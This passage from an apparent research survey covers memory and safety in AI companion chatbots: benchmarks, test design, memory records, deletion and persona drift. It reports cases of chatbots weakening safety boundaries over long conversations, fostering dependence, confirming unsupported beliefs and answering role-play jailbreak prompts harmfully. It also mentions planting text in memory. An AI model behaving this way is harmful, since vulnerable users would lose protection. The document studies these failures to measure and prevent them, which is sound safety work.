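LoCoMo also has questions that the conversation can't answer, which test whether a system identifies them as unanswerable. *RecMem* (2026) describes leaving them out as standard practice, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the methods it compares don't support them. These questions are among the most useful for testing a companion chatbot, because without them a system isn't penalized for inventing a name for a user's husband when the conversation contains no information about him.

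*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to how people use assistants. It places the evidence for each of its 500 questions among unrelated sessions, in a history of about 115,000 tokens in the shorter version and 1.5 million in the longer one. The simulated user reveals facts in passing, for instance by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The test includes 78 questions about facts that changed and 56 about things the assistant said. Of the 500 questions, 30 rest on a false premise that the system should reject.

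*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published LongMemEval scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, model and test version. It also notes that every answer on the test is a fact that someone explicitly stated. A system could therefore score well without noticing unstated patterns, such as a user cancelling plans when she feels low.

HorizonBench, first released in April 2026, tests whether a model can infer a new preference from a life event. Li and colleagues gave models the full six-month history and a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra chose the right reply 28.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the shortfall may come from the questions themselves. Three people read the user's messages about the event for 60 such questions, and the majority chose the intended new preference in 87%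 of cases.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 52% of the questions on changed preferences correctly when it received the full history, but only 40% to 43% when it received ten turns selected by search. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event behind the change in 18.5% of cases, less often than a random draw of the same size would have (22.1%). A message about a new job usually doesn't mention how the user now likes to receive advice, so it shares few words with a question about that. HorizonBench doesn't test what a model would write unaided, because the model chooses among five ready-made replies.

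RealCompanion, released by Behnam and colleagues in October 2026, is the only one of the four built on real relationships. Two of its ten participants account for 73% of the 27,218 messages. The test scores whether a system finds the earlier message it needs, uses it well, and avoids bringing up the past when it isn't relevant.

Models did badly at judging when a reply should draw on earlier messages. One model read each message with the three before it and had to decide whether a reply needed anything older. It identified 6 of the 40 messages that needed older context and wrongly flagged 40 others. Another model, given ten earlier messages not selected for relevance, brought up the past in 60.8% of the cases where it had no reason to.

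Behnam and colleagues also had three AI systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, describe each person from the full history. The systems recovered 86% to 89% of the reference description's content, but 41% to 44% of what they wrote wasn't in it. A companion chatbot that over-interprets its user like this could still pass a test that measures only recall.

ANCHOR scores a companion's character, while PS-Bench and PersistBench test whether memories lead to harmful or flattering answers. None of these benchmarks sets a boundary and checks whether the chatbot still keeps it weeks later, as the relationship changes.

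### A test with one fact and one boundary

A developer could combine these methods in a single test, with a simulated Dana as the user:

1. In session one, Dana mentions in passing that her brother Luis works in Leeds. She also asks for help stopping her antidepressants, and the chatbot should refuse unless her doctor is involved. If it doesn't refuse, the tester records a safety failure and inserts a scripted refusal so that the test can continue.
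2. Thirty or more unrelated sessions follow. Some runs use neutral talk about cooking and work, and others use affectionate talk, which may weaken the boundary more.
3. Halfway through, the fact changes once. In some runs Dana says that Luis has moved to Toronto, and in others she mentions only that he is dreading his first Canadian winter. The boundary stays the same.
4. At several points, the tester puts each test question to a separate copy of the conversation, as Chen did. Direct questions ask where Luis lives and what the chatbot said about the tablets. Indirect ones ask when to ring Luis after his shift, or how to "start clean" before a holiday.
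5. The tester also asks for the name of Luis's wife, whom Dana has never mentioned, and for a soup recipe, which needs nothing from the past.

The tester then asks the same questions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model can read | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | The system prompt and the question | How the chatbot treats a stranger, and how often it guesses a fact correctly |
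| Fresh conversation, memory on | Stored memories, but no earlier turns | What the memory system kept and retrieved |
| Full history | Every earlier turn, word for word | What the model does when no information is missing |

If the chatbot correctly identifies Luis with the full history but not in a fresh conversation, the memory system is probably at fault. If it refuses to help a stranger stop taking the tablets but helps Dana in both other conditions, something in her history or memories is weakening the refusal.

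Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison in August 2024. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly when it could read the whole history, but ChatGPT, which used the same model but relied on its own memory, answered 58%. The scores are now only of historical interest, but the 34-point gap directly measures how much accuracy was lost by using the memory system.

The prompts also need to describe the material the same way in each condition. Behnam and colleagues found that models brought up the past more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, when the prompt called ten earlier messages "retrieved memories" instead of turns from the chat.

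Recall, contradiction and safety need separate scores, because a reply can pass on one and fail on another. These are possible replies to Dana's request to start clean:

| Reply | Recall | Contradiction | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and mentions its earlier refusal | Correct | No | Safe |
| Refuses but says she has never asked before | Wrong | No change in the boundary | Safe |
| Mentions its earlier refusal, then helps her stop without her doctor | Correct | Yes | Unsafe |

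A chatbot that had helped Dana in session one and again in week six would be consistent but still unsafe. A changed answer isn't always a failure, either. If her doctor has since agreed a plan with her, the chatbot can discuss it without breaking the boundary it set.

### How many runs are enough?

A failure that is rare in any one session can become likely over a long relationship. If a chatbot has a 0.5% chance of breaking a boundary in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 sessions is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

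Real sessions aren't independent. A false memory can return in session after session, and some users have much riskier conversations than others. Suppose one user in ten faces a 5% chance of failure per session and the rest face none. The average is 0.5% per session, but after 200 sessions almost everyone in the risky group has had at least one failure, and typically about ten. About 10% of all users are affected, compared with 63% if every user faced an independent 0.5% chance in each session. Testers should therefore report failures per user as well as per session.

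A chatbot that passes every test run may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were 1% per session, 300 independent runs would all pass about 5% of the time (0.99^300). So 300 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, 87% of users would have at least one failure in 200 independent sessions. At a rate of 0.05%, about 10% of users would. To support a rate below 0.05% with the same confidence, a tester needs roughly 6,000 runs without a failure.

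Those runs also have to be independent. If a tester makes thirty copies of each of ten conversations and asks one question in each copy, the 300 answers are closer to ten independent runs than to 300, because copies of the same conversation share any history that might cause a failure.

Steenstra and colleagues tested each chatbot with 30 patient pairings, which they considered enough because more pairings would barely have narrowed their estimates. For some events that never happened in these tests, their method counted a single pairing as sufficient. But the estimate for a rare event stays at zero until the event first occurs, so it can look stable after too few tests. Thirty independent runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

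### When the simulated user drifts

Testers can't ask thousands of people to spend six weeks with an experimental companion, so they often use a language model to play the user. For example, in the February 2026 framework by Steenstra and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays 15 patients with alcohol use disorder, who each have up to four weekly sessions with an AI therapist. After each of the therapist's messages, Gemini updates ten ratings of the patient's state, such as hopelessness and confidence in staying sober, before writing the patient's reply. Between sessions, it writes a journal of the patient's week and determines whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse.

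Nine clinicians and students rated the simulated patients' realism at an average of 3.77 out of 5. But the simulated patient is itself a chatbot with a persona, so it can drift too. Steenstra and colleagues warn that in longer simulations a patient may become more agreeable, like the underlying model. If a hostile patient became pleasant for that reason, it would look like the therapist had succeeded.

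They did not measure this drift, but one reviewer noticed something like it within a first session. A patient who was supposed to be ready to change "became less like the original persona description" and sounded hopeless.

If a simulated Dana gradually stopped asking about her tablets, the chatbot's boundary would look stronger than it is. Something similar may have happened in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, where a classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on. A tester can check for this drift by asking the simulated user the same questions about its persona at each stage, and can report separately any runs in which the answers change without a scripted reason. Scripting all of the user's messages would prevent drift, but the user could then no longer respond to what the chatbot says.

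Long tests also lose users, and a test that doesn't count those who leave can make the worst chatbot look like the safest. Steenstra and colleagues planned 720 sessions but completed 369, because many simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide between sessions. All the patients of one deliberately harmful chatbot left after the first session. That chatbot recorded fewer self-harm crises than the others, probably because its patients left before they had one.

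The simulation also found that simulated patients who read an official booklet about drinking had 489 adverse outcomes, compared with 217 to 362 for the four ordinary chatbots. The booklet may be less helpful, or the model playing the patients may predict decline when nobody responds to them. It is hard to tell which, because there were no human patients to compare with.

### Judging the replies

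Model judges are much more reliable for some of these scores than for others. The judge used by Wu and colleagues agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time, mostly on questions with short factual answers. A similar judge could probably score whether the chatbot correctly states where Luis lives. It is much harder to judge whether a warm reply has started to undermine a boundary, and Chen's human annotators barely agreed with each other on such replies. People should therefore check a sample of the safety and contradiction scores, without knowing which condition produced each reply.

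Using language models for every role adds another risk. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that an AI therapist and a simulated patient trained on similar text may interact more smoothly than a therapist and a human would. A judge model trained on similar text could also miss the same problems they do.

### Real conversations and changing models

Real logs would avoid the problem of simulated users, but few people would want to publish theirs. All ten participants in RealCompanion consented to the release of their logs. Behnam and colleagues replaced names and other identifiers and had a model rewrite every message. They kept what people said about their health, because a reply that ignored it would often be wrong. They acknowledge that a text can still show signs of who wrote it after identifiers are removed. The operator's own ethics committee approved the release, and no independent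 review board was involved. The participants' consent also doesn't cover the relatives and friends they discussed. Rewriting the messages may also erase small changes in wording that would have shown a shift in a companion's manner.

Tests of a live product have a different problem, because the company may change the model partway through. Steenstra and colleagues used an OpenAI model whose name ends in "latest", a label that OpenAI can reassign to a newer version. If a companion grows more possessive between weeks three and four, the cause could be the accumulated conversation or an unannounced update.

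Replaying six weeks of conversation in one afternoon would reduce that risk, but it could miss failures that depend on elapsed time. In Emotion Machine's earlier system, for example, an unused memory loses rank with every hour. The operator can simulate this by changing the dates, but an outside tester has to wait.

An outside tester can look for updates to a chatbot by opening a new account each week and asking the same safety questions on the new account and an old one. If the answers change on both at the same time, an update is the likely cause. If they change only on the old account, its history is the more likely cause, although an update to the memory system could have the same effect. To tell these two causes apart, the operator would have to keep the old version of the chatbot available and run both versions on the same saved history.

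## How can memories be stored and corrected so that errors do not spread?

If tests show that a chatbot keeps misstating facts about a user's life, its developer can change how the software writes, updates, retrieves or deletes memories. Most of these changes require extra computation, and some remove information the user wanted the chatbot to keep.

### What a record needs besides the fact

Many memory entries are a single sentence, such as "Dana's sister has cancer". That sentence doesn't show who told the chatbot this, when, or whether it was part of a story. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) therefore gives each memory an "owner", the person it is about, and a "source", the person who said or observed it. If both fields are correct, a parent's question about a child's ADHD would not be stored as a fact about the parent. *LatticeMind* (2026), a design for groups of AI agents that share a memory,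 also records the evidence, a timestamp and a status (proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded).

A record should also distinguish what the user said from what the model guessed. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare real ChatGPT memories with users' messages. It rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a guess that someone is depressed could affect months of replies. The record should label lines from role-play separately.

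The table shows how these fields would change the false entry from Dana's hypothetical case if the software compared each new entry with the user's exact words before saving it.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Dana's sister has cancer | Dana's sister had a clear biopsy |
| About | None | Dana's sister |
| Said by | None | Dana |
| Date | None | Evening 10 |
| Exact words | None | "my sister's biopsy came back clear" |
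| Kind | None | Stated as fact |
| Status | None | Current, replaces "awaiting biopsy result" |
| Use for | None | Conversations about her sister |

On evening 38, Dana asks what she should plan for her sister's visit. With the first record, the chatbot offers sympathy and suggests a quiet weekend. With the second, it can reply that the biopsy was clear when Dana last mentioned it, and suggest going out to celebrate. The chatbot has no record of a next check-up for her sister, so if Dana asks when it is, the chatbot should say it isn't sure she ever told it.

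The exact words are probably the most useful addition, because someone can use them to find an error long after the original message has left the context window. But storing them means the operator keeps more of the user's private conversation. The prompt usually needs only the content and date, so the other fields can stay in the database.

### When two facts conflict

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. If Dana says her brother Luis has moved from Leeds to Toronto, a new fact replaces an old one. If she says he never lived in Leeds, she is correcting a mistake. If she calls him quiet with family and talkative at work, both descriptions are true. A rule that always keeps only the newest statement would delete a true description in the last case.

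Overwriting the old value also makes it harder for the chatbot to answer questions about the past. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 short cases, each with six memories and one new piece of evidence. A system that rewrote its memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while every other method scored at least 95%.

Overwriting can also make a mistaken update permanent. In an experiment in *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), a memory store accepted a wrong value, and a later message retracted it without repeating the original value. The store always recovered the original value if it had kept it and marked it as replaced, but never if it had deleted it.

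It is therefore better to keep old values but show the model only the current one. To do this, the software has to recognise which statements concern the same thing, which proved difficult in ordinary conversation. Even with the larger of two extraction models, Qin and Lu's system filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 separate headings, so new facts rarely replaced old ones.

Keeping the original messages and dropping any that a later one had replaced was more successful. On 78 questions about changed facts, the share of outdated answers fell from 23.6% to 10.9%. Applying the method to all types of question, however, cut accuracy from 29.3% to 15.2% on those that required adding things up. If a user mentioned several films, the software treated each new film as a replacement for the last, so it could no longer count them. A companion chatbot could make the same mistake with a user's friends.

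When one fact changes, other memories may also become doubtful. If Luis moves to Toronto, an entry about the best time to call him needs checking. Wang and colleagues link such memories, so that when one is replaced, the system flags those that depend on it. Their system gave 11 wrong answers out of 300 without this flagging and 3 with it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The researchers also supplied the links by hand, which a companion app couldn't do for each user.

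A different check, which looks for questions that assume an outdated fact, such as "Which train should I take to see Luis in Leeds?", made a much larger difference. The system answered 50 of 100 such questions wrongly without the check and the correction it adds to the prompt, and only 3 with them. *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 conflict scenarios, also found that models are easily misled by these questions, and that a model can recognise a memory as outdated without applying the update.

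The check needs up to one extra model call per question. These calls add up for a companion that replies thirty times an evening, so Wang and colleagues suggest running the check only when some of the retrieved text is out of date.

### Finding the right memory, or admitting there is none

Similarity search finds memories with related wording, which may be about the wrong person. Deng and Sinchaisri put ten separate conversations, each between two people, into one store and asked about speakers who shared a name with someone else. In 54% of cases, the prompt included a fact from another speaker's conversation. A companion's store rarely covers so many unrelated people, but a user may well have two friends called Alex. To keep them apart, the "about" field has to identify a particular person, because a first name alone would fit both.

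Searching memories by purpose would help stop a chatbot from raising true facts when they aren't relevant, such as the divorce that one kept mentioning when Brian Del Rosario asked about his schedule. But if a memory's purpose is too narrow, the chatbot can miss a warning. For example, if the software marks Dana's bad experience of stopping her antidepressants as relevant only to questions about medicine, it won't retrieve that memory when she says she wants to "start clean" before a holiday. The software should mark memories about serious risks as relevant to many topics, even if it sometimes retrieves them unnecessarily.

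The software also needs to be able to return nothing when no stored memory is relevant. Deng and Sinchaisri tested their memory stores with 1,800 questions taken from other conversations, which the stores therefore couldn't answer. Without a relevance check, the search returned nothing for only 7.3% of them. For the rest, the model received irrelevant memories that it could use to construct an answer.

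A minimum similarity score would filter out some of these memories, but Pulipaka and colleagues found that a strict one left the chatbot almost unable to recall what it needed. The software could also add a note to the prompt that it found no record on the subject. This might lead the model to write "I'm not sure I remember" instead of guessing, though it might still guess.

### Deleting a fact and its copies

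Some systems let memories expire. The companion toy by Gupta and Hsu uses a formula modelled on human forgetting:

retention = e^(−t/S)

Here t is the number of days since the software last used the memory, and S is its strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. The software deletes a memory when its retention falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, an unused memory would last about three days, and one used nine times would last about thirty days after its last use. The developers' tests didn't simulate the passage of time, so we don't know whether the toy forgets the right things.

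Like Emotion Machine's ranking, this formula disadvantages important subjects that rarely come up. It would make more sense to set expiry dates by type of memory, so that a record of a cold expires after two weeks but a record of a drug allergy is kept permanently.

Other systems only lower the rank of old memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, points out that a low-ranked record is still in the store and the right question can still retrieve it. Lowering a memory's rank therefore doesn't meet a user's request for the operator to delete it.

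Even when a memory is actually deleted, copies of it often remain. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent a private code. The agent saves the message and later writes a summary that repeats the code. Deleting the message leaves the summary readable in later sessions.

The rest of the conversation can also give the fact away. *MemCut* (2026) tested three kinds of deletion on 456 facts across several memory systems:

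| What the software deleted | Share of facts still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94–100% |
| The message that disclosed the fact, and entries derived from it | 85–99% |
| Entries found by searching for the fact | 48–86% |
| Entries that a language model chose from twenty search results | 39–76% |

A user who deletes the message "I'm pregnant" may leave behind others about her due date, morning sickness and baby names. Deleting all of them would erase much of what the chatbot has stored about her year, so it should probably ask her which ones to delete.

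*MemLeak* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in memories that include images. Leaks fell from 48.7% to 12.0% when the system traced which records came from a deleted fact. A model that then scanned the remaining images for related content reduced leaks to 2.0%, but it flagged 21% of those images for removal. Source links therefore help with both deletion and checking accuracy, because the software can use them to find the summaries it has to rewrite.

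### ZifaMem, a memory system for companions

The company ZifaCorp builds memory specifically for AI companions. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, describe a system with four layers: recent turns, a summary of each session, memories of particular episodes, and an overall model of the user. A session summary becomes an episode if its importance reaches 0.5 or the session included an emotional peak. To choose memories for a reply, the software ranks them by a sum:

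score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

Strength depends partly on a memory's age and how often the software has used it. Because the formula adds its terms, long disuse can't reduce a score to almost nothing, as it can in Emotion Machine's formula, which multiplies them. If strength runs from 0 to 1, Dana's month-old antidepressant entry would score at least 0.60 and yesterday's music entry at most 0.62. Under Emotion Machine's formula, the music entry would score eight times as high as the antidepressant entry.

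In July 2026, the researchers compared ZifaMem with other ways of giving a model its history. They replayed real conversations, had a model answer one further message, and used a model judge to score the answer. The "full history" condition included the whole conversation word for word, so the model wasn't missing any information. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| What the model received | Followed preferences about content | Followed preferences about style | Emotional intelligence (1–5) |
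|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49% | 51% | 3.63 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 64% | 66% | 4.46 |
| Excerpts found by search | 74% | 77% | 4.14 |
| ZifaMem | 63% | 66% | 4.26 |

All three alternatives beat the full history, but ZifaMem did no better than Mem0. On style preferences, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main comparison, the difference was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +5.7, so the data are consistent with either system being better. Simple excerpts beat ZifaMem by 11 points on both kinds of preference, and both intervals excluded zero by a wide margin. Fang and colleagues think this is because excerpts keep the user's exact wording, which summaries lose.

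The paper's main positive result is an 11.4% rise in emotional intelligence compared with using the full history, averaged across four models. The interval for that average, 6.3% to 17.1%, excludes zero, but the individual intervals for two of the models include it. The average also leaves out Gemini, which gained 0.14 points in one valid comparison and nothing in another, with both intervals including zero. "Emotional intelligence" here means only that the reply recognised and engaged with earlier emotional context, not that the companion stayed emotionally consistent from one session to the next.

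ZifaMem also had no proven advantage in long conversations, where a companion needs memory most. With histories of about 104,000 tokens, it scored 3.55 out of 5, while a model that read only the last 32,000 tokens scored 3.43. The interval for the difference ran from −0.66 to +0.89. The researchers used 48 questions at each length and estimate that they would need about 150 to detect an effect of this size. ZifaMem did worse than the model with the shortened history on questions about time, probably because its summaries drop dates.

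ZifaMem lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for telling fiction from reality, a skill that matters directly for safety, by 10 points (interval −19 to −1). The other models showed no clear change. Fang and colleagues warn that summarising can make role-play look like fact, and they recommend explicitly tagging fiction.

No people rated the replies. The researchers also didn't test ZifaMem without its emotional tags, so the improvement may not have come from the tags. Several of the researchers work for the company, though they report the unfavourable results plainly.

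### Full history, excerpts, summaries or records?

Qin and Lu compared the cost and accuracy of several designs, using 500 questions from LongMemEval and a small model with four billion parameters. The last column is a judgement about each design and is not based on an experiment.

| What the model reads | Correct answers | Tokens per question | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 27.0% | 106,000 | Every word, but far too many to check |
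| Five long excerpts | 45.8% | 11,000 | The original words |
| Twelve short excerpts | 52.6% | 3,000 | The original words |
| Extracted facts, old values overwritten (Mem0) | 39.4% | Not reported | A short list without its history |
| Structured records | Similar to long excerpts | 1,000 | Each current value, its source and what it replaced |
| Summaries | Not tested | Not tested | Readable text, but omissions don't show |

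The full history fitted in the model's window, so the poor score came from failing to use the text. A larger model would probably do better, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse with the full history in the ZifaMem experiments. Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2 followed preferences about as well with the full history as with ZifaMem. The token counts also leave out the processing needed to write structured records, since a model has to process new messages as they arrive, even if no one asks about them later.

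It seems best for a companion chatbot to keep the original messages, retrieve short excerpts for preferences and shared history, and maintain structured records for facts that change or could cause harm. The software could then check the records for errors against the original messages, but it would have to store more private text.

### What users can see and change

According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, the major assistants all let users turn memory off and offer some way to view, edit or delete it. ChatGPT's controls are under "Personalization" in its settings, and Claude's and Gemini's are in a memory section. ChatGPT users can also correct or block an entry and see which memories influenced an answer. Google lets users keep personalisation on while blocking specific information from coming up again. A month earlier, Glasp described Gemini's profile as invisible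 to users, so either the feature changed or one of the descriptions is wrong.

Companion apps seem to offer less, and Paradot asked users to upgrade before they could see their memories at all.

There is little evidence that people use these controls. According to the article in Hindustan Times, many users don't know about them or never check them, but it gives no figures. Three people interviewed for the article had changed how they use memory. Mike Taylor and a Harvard AI scientist keep it off, while Del Rosario uses separate chatbots for separate parts of his life. All three work in technology, so they are hardly typical. The donated ChatGPT histories aren't enough to tell whether people use the controls, because the search for explicit memory requests covered only messages and would have missed changes made in the settings.

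An operator therefore shouldn't rely on users to find errors on a settings page. The chatbot could instead check a doubtful memory when it is about to use it, for example by asking Dana whether Luis is still in Leeds. This question briefly interrupts the conversation and gives her a natural chance to correct the record. Too many such questions would make the chatbot seem forgetful, so it should ask only about old facts and facts with serious consequences.

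The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, has drafted legislation that would require a chatbot's memory to be wiped between sessions with teenagers. This would stop errors from carrying over and prevent a chatbot from building on a teenager's harmful state of mind for weeks. But it would also erase warning signs, such as a past overdose, unless the law allowed an exception.

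### Memory as a safety boundary

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose that operators govern memory separately from the model, with rules for writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting it. They worry that stored text becomes "silently authoritative", meaning that the system later treats a passing remark or a mistake as established knowledge. Under their proposal, each new memory would need a type, a source, a limited scope and an expiry date, and would have to pass a policy check before being saved. Old or poorly sourced memories could not influence high-impact actions without verification. The system would store little by default, and people could review and revoke what it stored. These rules would also make it harder for someone to plant text in memory that changes later answers.

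The proposal is a perspective piece with no new experiments, but evidence supports parts of it. Keeping sources helped with deletion in *MemLeak*, and in Qin and Lu's work, keeping replaced values made wrong updates reversible. Nobody has yet shown that the whole set of rules makes a companion chatbot safer.

Storing little also conflicts with what companion apps sell. As a compromise, an operator could be strict only about memories where an error could hurt someone. The chatbot could remember Dana's favourite band based on one guess, but it would rely on a memory about her medication only if it had her own words, with a date. OpenAI already keeps one kind of sensitive information apart from ordinary memory in its safety summaries, which are temporary notes about earlier signs of danger.

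These rules cover whether a memory is accurate, current and permitted, but not how it affects the model's answers. Three true memories about hiking and family can satisfy every rule and still make a harmful request look acceptable. To address this, the operator needs a safeguard that acts when the model answers, such as the reminder that Guo and colleagues tested.

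## How can safety behaviour be kept steady across turns and sessions?

Even with flawless records, Dana's chatbot could tell her on evening 40 that she needs nobody else. To prevent this, an operator can change the text the model reads, the model's internal activity as it writes, or the model's training. The operator can also pass warnings from one session to the next, or interrupt the conversation. Changing the text is easiest, since even an app that rents its model from another company controls the prompt.

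### Repeating the persona and the rules

By the fifth evening, about 27,000 tokens of conversation separate the system prompt from Dana's newest message. A reminder repeats part of the system prompt just before the model writes its reply.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models played students with ADHD telling a friend about their day at school. The same four models also scored how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the student was losing the assigned traits.

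| What the software inserted | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| A two-sentence reminder, on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The whole persona, on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| An instruction about the traits that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period when reminders could take effect, which is why a student whose decline slowed by 87% still lost nearly 8 points overall.

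Reminders given on a fixed schedule soon lost their effect. The score stayed roughly level over stretches with a reminder and fell by about 5 points over stretches without one, though that drop includes the steep fall at the start. Waiting to give a reminder until a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule, perhaps because the character had already drifted by then.

In the most effective method, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. For Dana's chatbot, the instruction might be to ask about her friends again, starting with the dinner she cancelled. The 87% probably overstates how well this method works, because the model writing the instructions was given scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. To use this method, a companion's operator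 would first have to decide which behaviours to track.

In *AI YOU Town*, a model rewrites the reminder every ten turns as a short description of the character, including its values, boundaries and recent commitments. Over 100 turns, eight fictional characters scored 4.48 out of 5 for fidelity with this refresh and 3.61 with a fixed prompt. The fixed-prompt version also included the whole conversation, while the refreshed one used only the description and recent context, so the shorter text may explain part of the gain. In a second test, seven characters played the party game Werewolf, where they accused and tried to persuade one another. The refresh kept their traits closer to the target with three of four models, but not with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

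Such a description could preserve "I won't be your only support" long after evening 4 has left the context window. But the model also adds newly expressed beliefs and commitments to it, and after a month of affection it might record that the chatbot has promised always to be there. It would be safer to keep the boundaries in a part of the description that the model can't rewrite.

Those two studies measured character, not safety. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* measured how far a chatbot confirms unsupported beliefs, which is one aspect of safety. It used nine simulated users, each in three 12-turn conversations. The chatbot received repeated grounding prompts in one conversation, a safety-minded persona at the start of another, and neither in the third.

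Repeated grounding lowered the confirmation score, which runs from −1 to 4, by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). It lowered the score by only 0.03 points more than the single framing did, with an interval from 0.20 points lower to 0.18 points higher. The pilot's conversations lasted twelve turns, less than half of one of Dana's evenings, so the opening instruction had little time to lose its effect. The pilot therefore supports giving the model some safety framing, but it can't show whether repeating that framing matters by week six.

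### A one-time reset in long coding sessions

Programmers now let AI agents work on their code for hours, which produces much longer histories. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, most of them software work, and gave one with 1,242 user turns to 23 models. At 12 points in the session, they put unrelated questions to a copy of the conversation, as Chen did. When asked about its favourite programming language, one model chose Python after the real session, but replied that it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length.

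A model judge rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the standard assistant. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In the full set of sessions, the change was present at the first measurement and did not grow afterwards. Its size depends heavily on the judge, and even the direction of the average change differed among five model judges.

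Compaction, which summarises old conversation, did not reliably undo the drift. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by 0.03 points, within the margin the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. So operators of companion chatbots shouldn't assume that compaction resets the model's behaviour.

Ding and colleagues restored the standard manner by inserting one short exchange of about 78 tokens just before the test question. The exchange reminds the model that it is an AI with no aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrates a one-line answer. Scores rose to near the maximum on nearly all the models. The reminder nearly gives away the answer to a question about preferences, however, which makes this result less impressive. Models that had hardly drifted also scored near the maximum, and on separate tests of answer format, an exchange with the same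 structure but no persona worked just as well. The researchers conclude that the exchange acts as a general reset and doesn't correct drift specifically.

Little of this applies directly to companion chatbots. The test measures manner, and a companion is supposed to have favourites. Telling Dana's chatbot that it has no opinions about her would remove its persona along with the drift. Coding sessions also contain few affectionate replies for the model to imitate, so one reminder might last longer in a coding session than in Dana's conversations.

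An operator could still use the technique by placing a short exchange late in the prompt that restates the boundary about being her only support without changing the chatbot's humour. The operator would probably need to repeat the exchange, since Chen found that a dependent stance can outlast the prompt that created it.

### Limiting movement away from the default character

An operator who can read and change the model's internal numbers has a more direct method. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a pattern in those numbers that separates a model's default character, the helpful assistant, from the other characters it can play. They found it in four steps:

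1. They asked the model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 replies.
2. A model judge picked out the replies that fully adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers over each character's replies.
3. They did the same for the model answering as itself.
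4. They subtracted the average of all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant.

The difference is a direction, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its default character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed fairly close to it while they helped with coding or writing, but moved away when users talked through emotional problems or questioned the models about their own awareness. Both subjects are common in companion chats.

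Lu and colleagues limited this movement with activation capping. As the model processes each token, the software checks the position and moves it back if it has gone too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, v is the direction, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. At position 7, the minimum is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds two units towards the assistant end and the position becomes 5. The rest of h doesn't change. The method worked best when applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

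The main safety test used 1,100 prompts, each made up of an instruction to play someone likely to comply, followed by a harmful question. Without capping, the models Lu and colleagues studied answered 65% to 89% of these prompts harmfully. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, which would still leave harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts. Combined scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. However, the researchers chose the best of many settings by its results on these same tests, so the effect on new prompts might be smaller.

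The evidence most relevant to companion chatbots comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user told Qwen that they would never talk to anyone else, and Qwen promised to be with them forever. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the model remained supportive but gently suggested contact with other people. In another, Llama encouraged the user to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised serious distress in the same messages. The researchers don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible, and there are too few conversations to show how often capping would help.

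A companion's persona is some distance from the default assistant, so capping could weaken the character that the user chose. We can't tell from distance alone whether a character is dangerous. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were similarly far from the assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. In one replay, a capped model still played an insider-trading broker, but refused unethical requests or suggested lawful alternatives. This suggests that a role can survive capping, but the replay hardly tested whether Dana would still recognise her chatbot's warmth and humour.

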